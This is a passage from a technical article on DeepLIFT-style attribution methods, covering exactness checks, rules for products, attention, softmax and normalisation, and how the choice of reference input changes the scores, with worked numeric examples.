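| Smaller VMamba | 138 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Larger VMamba | 194 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Rounding alone would produce errors of this size in 64-bit arithmetic. The measure divides the error by the sum of the contributions' absolute values whenever that sum is larger than the correct total. An error can therefore be small by this measure but larger as a fraction of the correct total when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The gaps of about 10⁻⁷ reported earlier for MambaLIFT come from comparing its scores with the outputs of the original 32-bit networks.

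To test the audit, Kakati and Puhan planted four faults in the program. They swapped two scan directions, left out two of the paths that lead back to a shared quantity, ran part of the backward pass at lower precision, and used a wrong SiLU derivative for units whose total is the same in both runs. The audit caught all four, but the sums did not reveal the wrong derivative.

This is because the proof's sum multiplies the activation function's multiplier by Δz, so when Δz is zero, the multiplier's value has no effect on the total, though it does affect how the total is divided between the inputs. In the example network at x1 = 3 and x2 = 1.5, z in h2 is 1 in both runs, and the correct scores are about 1.67 and 5.33. If a faulty program used a derivative of 10 there instead of 1, the scores would be about −25.33 and 32.33 but would still sum to 7.

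The gradient comparison that exposed this fault works only with the plain linear rule for convolutions. MambaLIFT's main experiments use a different rule, which gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the unit's overall change. This rule keeps the sums exact, but it does not reduce to the gradient as the reference approaches the input.

### Two networks that compute the same function

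Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network is built, even when they add up exactly to the output's difference from its reference value. Their networks f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) compute the same function, but at (3, 1) the Rescale rule gives x1 and x2 scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in f, and 2 and −1 in g.

The networks differ only in the position of one bias term of −1. In f it belongs to the outer unit, and in g to the inner unit that receives x1.

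| Network | Slope of inner unit for x1 | Slope of inner unit for x2 | Slope of outer unit | Multipliers of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 and −1/2 |
| g | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 and −1 |

In f, the bias keeps the outer unit below its threshold at the reference, which halves the credit of both inputs. In g, the bias raises the threshold for x1 only, so x2 keeps its full credit. The bias receives no score in either network, but its position determines which inputs lose credit because of the threshold.

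DeepLIFT can also give nonzero scores to inputs that have no effect on the output. A network that computes f − g outputs 0 for every input, but its scores at (3, 1) are −0.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, the differences between the scores for f and g. These scores correctly sum to zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP fails the same test, but this depends on how LRP handles the bias. Basic LRP matches gradient×input in a ReLU network, so it gives 3 and −1 for both f and g. The version that leaves the bias out of the denominator gives the same values as DeepLIFT, which are 1.5 and −0.5 for f, and 2 and −1 for g.

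Avoiding the problem means giving up the single pass. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing about methods that always meet four requirements: the scores depend only on the function, they add up to the difference in output, an input that the function ignores gets zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their scores. Every such method adds up the gradient along a path from the reference to the input, as integrated gradients does, or averages the results over several such paths.

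The defence of DeepLIFT is mostly practical. Shrikumar and colleagues don't address the objection in the main text of their 2017 paper. They criticise integrated gradients more generally, saying it needs more computation and can still give highly misleading results, as in their example of the minimum of two numbers. Rescale does no better on that example, so it is an argument for RevealCancel. Captum's documentation describes the quality of Rescale scores as comparable to that of integrated gradients and recommends DeepLIFT for large datasets because it is much faster. Ancona and colleagues' experiments support the claim about quality for most of the networks they tried, but not for one whose units multiply changing quantities together.

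The objection also has a limited scope. With one hidden layer, Rescale equals integrated gradients, so two such networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. In deeper networks, many changes to the weights that preserve the function also preserve the scores. Examples are reordering the units in a layer, and doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights, which leaves its secant slope the same. Scores can change when a threshold moves from one layer to another, as it does between f and g.

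Some users also want an explanation that depends on the implementation. MambaLIFT divides the difference in a logit among the network's blocks, scan directions and internal paths, so two networks with different internal paths could not have the same division even if they computed the same function. This dependence is a drawback for a user who only wants to know which pixels mattered. Running integrated gradients on a sample of the same inputs would show how large the drawback is.

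## Operations with several changing inputs: products, pooling, attention and normalisation

The Rescale rule divides the change in an operation's output by the change in its input, so it works only for an operation with one input. A weighted sum has many inputs, but each adds its own separate term. Other operations mix their inputs more thoroughly. They multiply two activations, keep the largest of a group, or scale every number by the size of the others. For an operation y with changing inputs a and b, summation-to-delta requires only that

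mₐ·Δa + m_b·Δb = Δy.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so DeepLIFT needs an extra rule for every such operation.

### Products of two changing quantities

Ancona and colleagues show the problem with the function

h(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − 1) · ReLU(x2).

For the input (3, 2) and the reference (0, 0), each ReLU rises from 0 to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 4. The secant slopes are 2/3 for the ReLU that receives x1 and 1 for the other. A program that replaces derivatives with secant slopes only at activation functions still uses the ordinary derivative at the multiplication. The derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor, which is 2 in both cases. The scores are then 3 · 2/3 · 2 = 4 for x1 and 2 · 1 · 2 = 4 for x2. They sum to 8, twice the change in the output.

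Products like this are common in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. An LSTM, for example, multiplies its memory by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the memory it keeps. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT failed to produce meaningful scores on such networks. However, their formula for DeepLIFT has no rule for products, although Shrikumar and colleagues had already given one in 2016.

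Their rule comes from expanding the product y = a·b. Replacing a with a⁰ + Δa and b with b⁰ + Δb, and subtracting a⁰·b⁰, gives

Δy = b⁰·Δa + a⁰·Δb + Δa·Δb.

One can picture y as the area of a rectangle with sides a and b. When both sides grow, the area gains a strip along each side and a small rectangle in the corner. Each strip depends on the growth of one side, but the corner exists only because both sides grew. The rule gives half of the corner to each:

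Δy = (b⁰ + ½·Δb)·Δa + (a⁰ + ½·Δa)·Δb.

The multiplier of a is therefore the average of b over the two runs, and the multiplier of b is the average of a. For example, if a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 5, the product rises by 13.

| Multipliers | Credit to a | Credit to b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives at the actual input | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Derivatives at the reference input | 4 | 3 | 7 |
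| Averages of the two runs | 7 | 6 | 13 |

The joint term here is 2·3 = 6. Derivatives at the actual input count it twice, and derivatives at the reference leave it out.

In Ancona and colleagues' example, both multipliers at the product become 1, so x1 and x2 each get 2. Integrated gradients divides the same total of 4 into about 2.67 and 1.33. Shrikumar and colleagues call their multipliers only "viable choices", since giving the whole joint term to one factor would also preserve the sum. The argument for splitting the joint term equally is symmetry. The factor that changes second gets the joint term, so averaging over the two orders gives each factor half of it, and each factor's total is then its Shapley value for that one multiplication.

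Products also prevent the subtraction from fully removing the effect of biases. Suppose that y = (a + β)·c, where β is a bias of 1 and both a and c rise from 0 to 2. The output rises from 0 to 6. The rule multiplies each input's change by the average value of the other factor, so a gets 2 × 1 = 2 and c gets 2 × 2 = 4. Without the bias, each would get 2. The bias receives no score of its own, but its product with c adds 2 to the output, and the rule assigns that 2 to c.

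### Max pooling

A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each group. In the DNA network of the 2016 paper, each group covered 50 positions, so the layer's output showed how strongly a pattern appeared but not exactly where.

Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 rule for max pooling assigns the whole change in the maximum, Δy, to the activation that is largest on the actual input. That activation's multiplier is Δy/Δx, where Δx is the change in the activation, and the other multipliers are zero. The rule fails if a group goes from (2, 4) on the reference to (2, 1) on the actual input. The maximum falls from 4 to 2, but the first activation, which is now the largest, has not changed, so its multiplier would be −2/0, which is undefined. The 2016 proof multiplies and divides by Δx, which is valid only when Δx is not zero.

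Captum and SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, the SHAP library's code for TensorFlow networks, avoid this with a slightly different rule. They take M, the larger of the two maxima, and write

Δy = (M − y⁰) + (y − M).

The first bracket goes to the activation that is largest on the actual input, and the second to the one that was largest on the reference. One bracket is always zero, so the first of these activations gets any rise in the maximum and the second gets any fall. In the example, M is 4, so the first activation gets 0 and the second gets −2.

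The rule never divides by zero, because the activation that receives the credit has always changed. If the maximum rose, the activation that is now largest exceeds every value in the reference group, including its own reference value. If the maximum fell, the activation that was largest in the reference group must have fallen by at least as much.

However, the rule still gives everything to one activation. If a group goes from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the scores are 0 and 4, although the first activation alone would have raised the maximum to 3. Captum treats the same calculation differently when a programmer calls PyTorch's function for the larger of two numbers. For that function, as for multiplication, division and the smaller of two numbers, it averages the effect of each input over the two orders of change:

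Cₐ = ½·[f(a, b⁰) − f(a⁰, b⁰)] + ½·[f(a, b) − f(a⁰, b)].

The scores are then 1.5 and 2.5. Similarly, a network that computes the minimum of 3 and 1 as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2) gives scores of 0 and 1 under Rescale, but calling the minimum function directly gives 0.5 and 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that the scores depend on how the network is built therefore also applies to the choice between two library functions.

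### Attention

Modern language models multiply changing quantities in almost every layer. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers called an embedding. In an attention layer, each position computes a weighted average of lists of numbers, called values, from the positions it can read. The weights also depend on the text. The layer compares a "query" from the reading position with a "key" from each position it reads, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1.

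*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends DeepLIFT's approach to language models. It keeps the model's response fixed and runs the model on two prompts, the original and a copy in which an end-of-sequence token replaces each token under study. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. A phrase such as "the author of the play" might matter because it indicates which of two names in a passage the model should use, so a method needs to follow changes in both the attention weights and the values.

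For a position that reads tokens j with weights Pⱼ and values Vⱼ, the output is y = Σⱼ Pⱼ·Vⱼ. The product rule gives

Δy = Σⱼ P̄ⱼ·ΔVⱼ + Σⱼ ΔPⱼ·V̄ⱼ,

where a bar marks the average of the two runs. Suppose that a position reads two tokens. The weights go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25), the first value goes from 0 to 4, and the second value stays at 1. The output rises from 0.5 to 3.25, or by 2.75.

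| Change | Credit |
|---|---|
| First value, from 0 to 4 | 0.625 · 4 = 2.5 |
| Second value, unchanged | 0 |
| First weight, from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 · 2 = 0.5 |
| Second weight, from 0.5 to 0.25 | −0.25 · 1 = −0.25 |

The score that compares a query with a key is a sum of products, so Liang and colleagues apply the same rule to it. The backward pass uses the same matrix multiplications as ordinary backpropagation, but with averages in place of the actual values. Captum does this for any matrix product in which both matrices change.

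Gated layers also need a rule for products. SwiGLU, a common type, multiplies one set of activations, u, by SiLU(g), where g is a second set and SiLU(g) = g·sigmoid(g). DeltaTrace uses the averages of u and SiLU(g) for the multiplication and the secant slope for the SiLU.

Attention has a weight for every pair of positions, so storing all the weights takes a lot of memory for long texts. Liang and colleagues recompute the weights in small blocks and discard each block after use. The extra memory then grows in proportion to the length of the text, although the amount of arithmetic still grows with the square of the length.

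### Softmax

In the attention example, the weights come from a softmax over two scores, z1 and z2. If z1 rises from 0 to ln 3 (about 1.1) and z2 stays at 0, the weights go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.75, 0.25). The second weight falls even though z2 has not changed, because the weights have to sum to 1. Since only z1 changed, it should get all of the credit.

When a program calls softmax as a function, Captum breaks it into exponentials, a sum and a division. It first subtracts the largest score from all the scores, a standard precaution against numeric overflow that leaves the weights unchanged but affects the attribution. After the subtraction, the scores go from (0, 0) to (0, −1.1), so the later steps attribute the whole change to the second score. Captum then gives each original score a slope equal to its change after the subtraction divided by its change before. The slope of z1 is 0/1.1 =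 0, and z2 did not change before the subtraction, so both scores get an attribution of 0 although each weight has moved by 0.25.

If z2 instead rises by 0.001, the sums are correct again, but z2 gets credit for the entire 0.25 rise in the first weight, even though raising z2 lowers that weight. SHAP's *deep_tf.py* includes a comment that subtracting the maximum "might mess up the attributions", but the code subtracts it anyway and applies the same correction as Captum.

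DeltaTrace handles the dependence between the scores directly. Taking logarithms of the softmax gives

log Pⱼ = zⱼ − A, where A = log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

The term A is the same for every score, and its change is ΔA. The secant slope from log Pⱼ to Pⱼ is

ℓⱼ = ΔPⱼ / Δ(log Pⱼ).

Mathematicians call this ratio the logarithmic mean of the two probabilities, since it always lies between them. If the probability has not changed, ℓⱼ is the probability itself. The change in each weight is then

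ΔPⱼ = ℓⱼ·(Δzⱼ − ΔA).

The weights sum to 1 in both runs, so their changes sum to zero. That determines ΔA:

ΔA = Σₖ ℓₖ·Δzₖ / Σₖ ℓₖ.

Every ΔPⱼ is now an exact weighted sum of the changes in the scores. In the example, ℓ1 is about 0.617 and ℓ2 is about 0.361, so ΔA is about 0.693. The second weight changes by 0.361·(0 − 0.693) = −0.25, and since only z1 contributed to ΔA, the whole change is attributed to z1.

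In the backward pass, each score gets

m(zⱼ) = ℓⱼ·(m(Pⱼ) − m̄),

where m̄ is the average of the weights' multipliers, with each counted in proportion to its ℓ. The multipliers of the scores always sum to zero. If every score rises by the same amount, which leaves the weights unchanged, the contributions therefore cancel.

Liang and colleagues use the same formula for the final softmax over the model's vocabulary. The log-probability of a chosen token y changes by

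Δ(log p_y) = Δz_y − Σₖ (ℓₖ / Σₕ ℓₕ)·Δzₖ.

An input that raises every logit equally gets a score of zero here, without the separate step in which Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted the input's average contribution over the classes.

### Normalisation

Normalisation layers create a similar dependence, since they divide every activation by a measure of how large all of them are. Many language models use root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation. For d activations x1, …, x_d, it computes

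yᵢ = wᵢ·xᵢ/r, where r = √(mean of x² + ε).

The wᵢ are learned weights and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each output is a product of xᵢ and 1/r, both of which change between the runs. The product rule gives

Δyᵢ = wᵢ·[(average of 1/r)·Δxᵢ + x̄ᵢ·Δ(1/r)].

The remaining task is to divide Δ(1/r) among the activations. The change in a square is x² − (x⁰)² = 2·x̄·Δx, so the change in the mean square is exactly the sum of (2/d)·x̄ⱼ·Δxⱼ over the activations. Multiplying this change by a secant slope gives Δ(1/r).

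If two activations go from (1, 1) to (7, 1), with both weights equal to 1 and ε small enough to ignore, the root mean square rises from 1 to 5 and the outputs go from (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.2). The second output falls by 0.8 even though its activation has not changed. Only the change in x1 affected r, so the rule gives the whole −0.8 to x1. For the first output, x1 gets 0.6·6 = 3.6 for its own rise and 4·(−0.8) = −3.2 for the larger denominator, or 0.4 in total.

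Kakati and Puhan derive a rule for layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the activations before scaling them. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so the backward pass handles it by subtracting the mean of the multipliers. MambaLIFT uses the same calculation as DeltaTrace for the scaling. As the reference approaches the actual input, the rule's multipliers approach the layer's ordinary gradient.

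### The conservation theorem

Liang and colleagues prove that these rules fit together. Suppose that each operation v = f(u1, …, uₖ) in a network without loops has matrices D1, …, Dₖ, built from the two runs, such that

Δv = D1·Δu1 + … + Dₖ·Δuₖ.

The backward pass multiplies the multipliers of v by the transpose of Dⱼ, which is the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, to get the multipliers of uⱼ. Where several operations use the same quantity, it adds their results. If the pass starts with a multiplier of 1 at the response's log-probability F, then

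Σᵢ ⟨mᵢ, Δeᵢ⟩ = ΔF.

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The proof is the same as for single units, with matrices in place of slopes. Because the scores are additive, one can also sum them over a name, a sentence or a passage.

### Products of three factors

VMamba, the image classifier that MambaLIFT explains, contains products of three quantities that all change with the input image. At each step of a scan, the network adds τ·B·u to a running memory, where u is the current input feature, B determines how the network writes u into the memory, and τ is a step size.

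For a product a·b·c, the change has seven terms:

Δy = b⁰c⁰·Δa + a⁰c⁰·Δb + a⁰b⁰·Δc + c⁰·ΔaΔb + b⁰·ΔaΔc + a⁰·ΔbΔc + ΔaΔbΔc.

Kakati and Puhan give each of the first three terms to the factor that changed. They divide each of the next three equally between two factors, and the last one equally among all three. The credit for a is therefore

Rₐ = b⁰c⁰·Δa + ½·c⁰·ΔaΔb + ½·b⁰·ΔaΔc + ⅓·ΔaΔbΔc.

This is the Shapley value of a for the product. One could instead apply the two-factor rule twice, first to (ab) and c, then to a and b, but the result depends on which pair is grouped first. One could also change the factors one after another, which gives each joint term to the factor that changes last. If the factors start at 1, 1 and 1 and rise to 2, 3 and 4, the product rises by 23, and the options compare as follows.

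| Rule | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of joint terms | 5.5 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Grouped as (ab)c | 5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Grouped as a(bc) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Grouped as (ac)b | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| a changes first, then b, then c | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| c changes first, then b, then a | 12 | 8 | 3 |

Every row sums to 23, and the average of the three grouped rows is the first row.

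Kakati and Puhan measured how much this choice affects the scores for whole images. They explained the smaller VMamba's outputs for 1,000 photographs, changing only the rule for τ·B·u, and compared each set of scores with those from the equal split. They used a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two methods put the pixels in the same order, and a relative distance, which is the size of the difference between the two maps.

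| Rule for τ·B·u | Sum as a multiple of the correct total | Rank correlation | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped, three versions | 1 | 0.995 to 0.997 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| One after another, two orders | 1 | 0.83 and 0.85 | 0.43 and 0.37 |
| Joint terms left out | −0.007 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

Grouping the factors therefore makes little difference in this network, but changing them one after another makes a noticeable difference. Leaving out the joint terms makes the explanation unusable. The correlations only measure agreement with the equal split, so they can't show whether that split is right.

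An ordinary product of two factors had a larger effect. At every step, VMamba multiplies its memory by a decay factor before adding new information. MambaLIFT carries credit back through the memory using the average of the decay factor over the two runs. When Kakati and Puhan instead used the decay factor from the actual input, the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.94. With the decay factor from the reference input, it was 0.54. Both alternatives still gave exact sums, but the first assigns the joint term entirely to the memory and the second assigns it entirely to the decay factor. The effect may be large because credit passes through this product at every step, so small differences in the multiplier compound along the scan.

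DeltaTrace uses another method for Gated DeltaNet, a similar memory. It splits the changes in a whole layer in two one-sided ways, swapping the roles of the actual and reference values between them, and averages the two splits. The result is symmetric between the two runs but not always between the factors. For example, when the layer multiplies its old memory by a gate and then by a key, the memory and the key each get half of the term in which all three change, and the gate gets none.

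### Holding some factors constant

A simpler approach is to hold some of the factors constant, so that fewer joint terms arise. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RelP, using it to look for the small groups of units that produce a particular behaviour, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. For the backward pass, RelP fixes the attention weights, the denominators in RMS normalisation and the sigmoid factor in SiLU at their values on the actual input.

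The products in gated layers remain, because both of their factors still depend on the input. To avoid counting each product twice, RelP uses the half rule, which divides the gradient by two at each one. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores then sum to the output. Their proof treats the gated layer as a function whose output quadruples when its input doubles, compares the input with zero, and includes no bias terms.

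The half rule and DeepLIFT's product rule agree when the reference value is zero, since the average of 0 and b is b/2. They differ for other references. When a rises from 1 to 3 and b from 2 to 5, the half rule gives contributions of 5 and 4.5, which sum to 9.5, although the product rises by 13. This affects RelP when it compares two sentences, because it multiplies the gradient by the difference between two runs that are both far from zero.

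Fixing the attention weights also misses part of the change. In the example with two tokens, RelP would use the actual weight of 0.75 and credit 0.75·4 = 3 to the first value, although the output rose by only 2.75, and it would give no credit to the changes in the weights. A token that matters only because it directs attention to another token would get no score. In the normalisation example, fixing the denominator at 5 gives contributions of 1.2 and 0 to outputs that changed by 0.4 and −0.8.

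In return, RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. RelP did better in almost all of their comparisons, and about 200 units were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb nearly perfectly. They used the scores only to rank the units and then tested the selected group by running the original model, so an inexact sum mattered less than it would in a report of how much each token contributed.

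MambaLRP makes a similar trade-off. According to Kakati and Puhan, it holds the denominators in normalisation constant, along with τ, B and a third quantity, C, that controls how the network reads from its memory. This avoids double counting, but it gives all the credit to the content that passes through the memory and none to the quantities that select that content. MambaLIFT reports the contributions of the content and these quantities separately. In the smaller VMamba, the content had a positive average contribution in all 14 blocks, while the contribution of τ, B and C was negative in nine.

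## Choosing the reference

DeepLIFT takes the difference between the network's output on an input and its output on a reference input, and divides it among the input's features. The user chooses the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues say that a good choice depends on knowledge of the field, and they suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

So far, the reference for the example network has been (0, 0). Other references give different scores for the same input, (3, 1), and output, 9.

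| Reference | Reference output | Difference to divide | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| (1, 1) | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With (1, 1) as the reference, h1's total rises from 1 to 3 and h2's from 0 to 2. Both units stay on the straight part of the ReLU, so both secant slopes are 1 and the multipliers are 1 for x1 and 4 for x2. Input x1 rose by 2 and scores 2, while x2 did not change and scores 0. All three rows are correct, but each explains the output's difference from a different reference. In the second row's reference, x2 was already 1, so only x1 can account for the difference.

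### Inputs that match the reference

An input's score is its multiplier times its difference from the reference, so an input that equals its reference value always scores zero, even if the output depends on it. In the second row, x2 scores zero, although raising it from 1 to 1.1 would raise the output by 0.4. A zero score can therefore mean either that the output doesn't depend on the input or only that the input matches its reference. The multipliers help to tell these cases apart, since x2 still has a multiplier of 4.

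A black reference image gives a score of zero to the black pixels in a photograph of a black cat. Sarpong and Commey point out that black pixels are features too, and that measuring scores from zero confuses "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". A grey reference doesn't solve the problem, because it gives grey pixels a score of zero instead.

Some researchers use this blind spot on purpose. In *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences*, some input sequences contained masked stretches, filled with the letter N for "unknown". The references shuffled the known letters but kept the masked stretches as they were, so those stretches automatically scored zero. (The study used a relative of integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input's difference from the reference.)

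Liang and colleagues do something similar with prompts. DeltaTrace's reference changes only the tokens under study, so all the other tokens score zero. If a user masks a passage but not the question about it, the question's zero scores don't measure how much the answer depended on the question. The signs of the scores also apply only to this reference. A positive score means that the token supports the response more than an end-of-sequence token would in its place, but a different word might have supported it even more.

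### When zero changes its meaning

Subtracting a reference protects against the effects of biases only if the reference still represents the same thing when the inputs shift. Kindermans and colleagues (2017) argue in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* that if the biases compensate for a constant shift in the inputs, the outputs stay the same, so the explanations should too. The earlier example of a measurement on a shifted scale is one such case.

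Suppose both inputs to the example network go up by 1, from (3, 1) to (4, 2). To keep the totals of h1 and h2 the same, their biases have to change from −1 and 1 to −3 and 2. The totals are then 4 + 2 − 3 = 3 and 4 − 4 + 2 = 2, and the output is still 9.

| Method | Scores before the shift | Scores after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 3 and 4 | 4 and 8 |
| DeepLIFT, reference moved to (1, 1) | 1.5 and 3.5 | 1.5 and 3.5 |
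| DeepLIFT, reference left at (0, 0) | 1.5 and 3.5 | 0 and 6 |

As in the earlier example, gradient×input changes when the input values shift, while DeepLIFT's scores stay the same if the reference shifts with them. If the user keeps the reference at literal zeros, it is now the point that was (−1, −1) before the shift. The reference output drops from 4 to 3 and the secant slope of h1 falls from 3/4 to 1/2, so x1 gets a score of 0 and x2 a score of 6. The scores change because the input is being compared with a different reference, even though the biases still cancel in the subtraction.

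Ordinary preprocessing shifts inputs in this way. Image programs commonly subtract an average colour from every pixel before passing the image to the network. Kakati and Puhan note that their mean-colour reference is all zeros after this step, whereas a black image is all zeros before it. Two users who both set the reference to zeros can therefore get different references if one does so before the subtraction and the other after it.

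An all-zero reference can mislead in genetic data too. *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction* (Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues, 2026) explains a network that predicts ancestry from 229,986 positions at which people's DNA varies. In the raw data, a zero means that both of a person's copies match the standard reference genome. After standardisation, a zero means the average value in the training data, which the paper interprets as missing information. Its main results use the standardised zero as the reference.

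Zero can be a poor reference even when its meaning is clear. *scATD* describes a model that predicts whether cancer cells resist a drug, based on how active each gene is. With a reference of zero activity, each gene appeared to affect resistance in only one direction, however active it was. One likely reason is that activity can't be negative, so its difference from zero never changes sign. The model instead uses each gene's average activity as the reference, so that a gene can push the prediction one way when it is more active than average and the other way when it is less active. The resulting rankings of genes agreed almost perfectly with rankings based on several reference samples.

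### References for DNA

DNA has no obvious neutral letter to use as a reference. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), a review of genetic applications, reports that the reference can significantly affect the accuracy of the scores and that there is no consensus on how to choose it.

One option is to set all four numbers at each position to zero. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, does this and describes the result as a sequence of unknown letters. Another is to use the background frequencies of the letters. For their artificial sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues set the numbers for A, C, G and T at every position to 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. If the actual letter is A, the four differences are 0.7, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.3, so the position's score compares A with a typical mixture of letters. No letter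 matches this reference exactly, which avoids the blind spot. However, no real sequence contains such a mixture, so the network has to process an input unlike anything in its training data.

Shuffling the letters of the actual sequence gives a more realistic reference. A common version, the dinucleotide shuffle, also preserves how often each pair of letters occurs side by side. According to *UniChrom*, which uses it with DeepLIFT, the shuffle keeps basic properties such as the share of Gs and Cs but breaks up the short patterns that regulatory proteins bind to. The scores should then reflect these patterns rather than the overall composition.

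Shuffled references are suitable only if the user wants to discount the sequence's letter composition. Suppose a network only counts Gs and Cs. Its output is the same for a sequence and all its shuffled copies, so there is zero difference to divide among the letters. Averaged over many shuffles, the Gs and Cs get positive scores and the other letters get negative scores that cancel them out. An all-zero reference would instead give the Gs and Cs credit for the whole count.

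Shuffling can also create a mismatch between a network's inputs. *Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation across cell types* describes a network that takes both DNA and methylation as input. Methylation is a chemical mark that, in this model, sits where a C comes before a G. Shuffling the DNA moved these sites, so the methylation data no longer matched the sequence. Integrated gradients then produced spikes in the methylation scores that were probably spurious. Unlike integrated gradients, DeepLIFT doesn't use points between the reference and the input, but its reference would have the same mismatch.

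The solution was to make two separate comparisons. For the DNA scores, the methylation pattern moved with the shuffled sites. For the methylation scores, the sequence stayed fixed and every site had a reference value of 0.95, representing a repressed state in most regulatory elements. This gave clean scores, but the two sets come from different comparisons, so they don't divide up a single difference in output.

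### Averaging over several references

A single shuffled copy matches the original at many positions by chance. In Shrikumar and colleagues' artificial sequences, two random letters are the same with probability 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.26. About 52 of the 200 positions would therefore score zero only because the shuffle put the same letter there. Another shuffle would put the zeros at different positions, so researchers usually average the scores over several shuffles.

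If the references are r1, …, rJ, the scores for each one sum to f(x) − f(rⱼ). Their averages therefore sum to

f(x) − [f(r1) + … + f(rJ)]/J,

which is the actual output minus the average reference output. In the example network, the references (0, 0) and (1, 1) give scores of 1.5 and 3.5, and of 2 and 0. The averages are 1.75 and 1.75, which sum to 3.5. The average reference output is 5.5, and 9 − 5.5 is also 3.5.

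Using their average, (0.5, 0.5), as a single reference would instead give scores of 2.5 and 2, which sum to 4.5. Averaging scores can also hide differences between them. The 1.75 for x2 is the average of 3.5 and 0, so it makes sense to look at the spread as well.

The number of references varies a lot between studies. The plant study used 10 shuffles per sequence, *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* used 20, and *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in vivo* used 100. If the shuffles are independent, the random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so going from 20 to 100 cuts it by slightly more than half. More shuffles don't correct for using the wrong type of reference.

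Each additional reference also takes more computing resources. Schreiber (2026) says in *Tangermeme* that most software for averaging DeepLIFT scores needs all of the references in the graphics processor's memory at once, which makes very large models hard to explain. The tangermeme toolkit processes them in batches without losing exactness. One shuffle per sequence is sometimes enough. Schreiber uses just one when testing how a network responds to a short pattern, because that analysis already averages the scores over 100 random sequences.

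Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues designed four sets of 96 references for their ancestry network. One set consists of real people chosen at random, and the other three are synthetic. The first synthetic set draws each genotype with equal probability, the second follows the frequencies in the whole dataset, and the third takes four samples from the frequencies of each of 24 populations, which gives every population equal weight. If all the references came from one population, the comparison would instead explain why the network assigned a person to another population rather than the reference population.

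### Real examples near the decision boundary

For tables of measurements, an all-zero row may describe something impossible. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, study neural networks used to detect attacks in records of internet traffic. Every real record belongs to a protocol, such as TCP, indicated by a 1 in one of several columns, so an all-zero record has no protocol.

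Their version of the method, PA-DeepLIFT, instead uses the training record whose logit for a class is closest to the threshold for choosing that class. When the record's logit is very close to the threshold, the scores sum to roughly the amount by which the logit of the input being explained exceeds the threshold. This suits an analyst who wants to know why the network raised an alarm rather than falling just short of the threshold.

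El-Mahmoud and colleagues left DeepLIFT's other rules unchanged, so their comparison isolates the effect of the reference. They replaced the highest-scoring features with average values and measured the correlation between the scores and the network's response. Averaged across four datasets, the correlation rose only from 0.51 with the zero reference to 0.54 with the real record. The real record's meaning is therefore a stronger reason to use it than this test result. However, the chosen record may use a different protocol from the record under study, and any feature that the two records share scores zero.

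Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues include a similar option, the person for whom the network is least certain among the 24 populations. A model that predicts a continuous quantity, such as temperature, has no such boundary. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, say that the choice of reference can distort the size or direction of an explanation in such models.

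### How much the choice changes an image explanation

Kakati and Puhan measured how the reference affects MambaLIFT. They used eight types of reference to explain the smaller VMamba's predictions for 1,000 photographs, with DeepLIFT's plain linear rule for convolutions. They compared each set of maps with the set from the mean-colour reference.

| Reference | Average difference in the logit | Rank correlation with the mean-colour map |
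|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 |
| Blurred copy, 5 pixels | 5.28 | 0.11 |
| Blurred copy, 10 pixels | 7.76 | 0.19 |
| Blurred copy, 20 pixels | 8.53 | 0.30 |
| One noise image | 8.95 | 0.26 |
| Average over four noise images | 8.95 | 0.39 |

The scores add up correctly in every row. The black and mean-colour references give almost the same total but nearly unrelated pixel rankings. Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to look for a reference with an output near zero would not help a user choose between them.

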